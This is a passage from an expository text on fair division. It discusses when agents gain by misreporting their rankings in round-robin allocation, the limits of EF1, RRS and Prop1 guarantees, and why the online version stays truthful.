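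The process always stops if an agent may only change its ranking by swapping two items, moving down an item that it currently gets and will still get after the swap. Ann's trick of ranking b above a is a change of this kind. With two agents, each such change brings the two rankings closer together, so there can be at most T(T − 1)/2 changes. However, the process can stop at an allocation that is not EF1. In one example with three agents and six items, an agent values its own final bundle at 4 and another agent's bundle at 5, even after removing the best item from the other bundle.

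The results also depend on what agents know. Suppose Ann values three items a, b and c at 3, 2 and 1, picks first, and knows only that picking truthfully gave her a and c, worth 4 in total. Three possible rankings by Bo are consistent with this outcome. If she now takes b first, she gets 3 against two of them and 5 against the third, so lying helps her only if Bo has the third ranking. Agents who always assume the best case can keep changing their rankings forever, and so can agents who maximise their average result.

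Cautious agents, who lie only if lying might help them and could never hurt them, are always truthful. As far as an agent can tell, the others might all rank the items in exactly the order they were taken. Any item she put off taking would then go to someone else. This fits an earlier result by Psomas and Verma, cited by Amanatidis and colleagues, that round-robin is not obviously manipulable.

### What truthfulness costs

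Online round-robin is truthful because agents do not choose which items to claim. Conitzer and colleagues' proof that the offline version satisfies RRS and Prop1 relies on that choice. The conflict between truthfulness and fairness extends beyond round-robin. With two agents and more than four items, no truthful procedure without payments always produces an EF1 allocation. For three or more agents, Huang and colleagues describe the existence of a fair and truthful procedure as an open problem.

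A truthful agent keeps its offline guarantees even if others lie, so fear of their lies is a poor reason to choose the online version when all the items are known in advance. The online version's advantage is that nobody benefits from studying the others' preferences, which may matter to a group where some members know much more than others.

This advantage requires the least sacrifice of fairness when an agent's favourite is worth the same to her in every decision, as under Borda valuations. Both versions then guarantee RRS and Prop1, but agents can still gain by acting strategically in the offline version. In the earlier example with two weeks of pizza or sushi, Ann can double her score by claiming the second week first if she knows Bo's rankings. Assigning turns by order of arrival removes this opportunity without weakening either guarantee.
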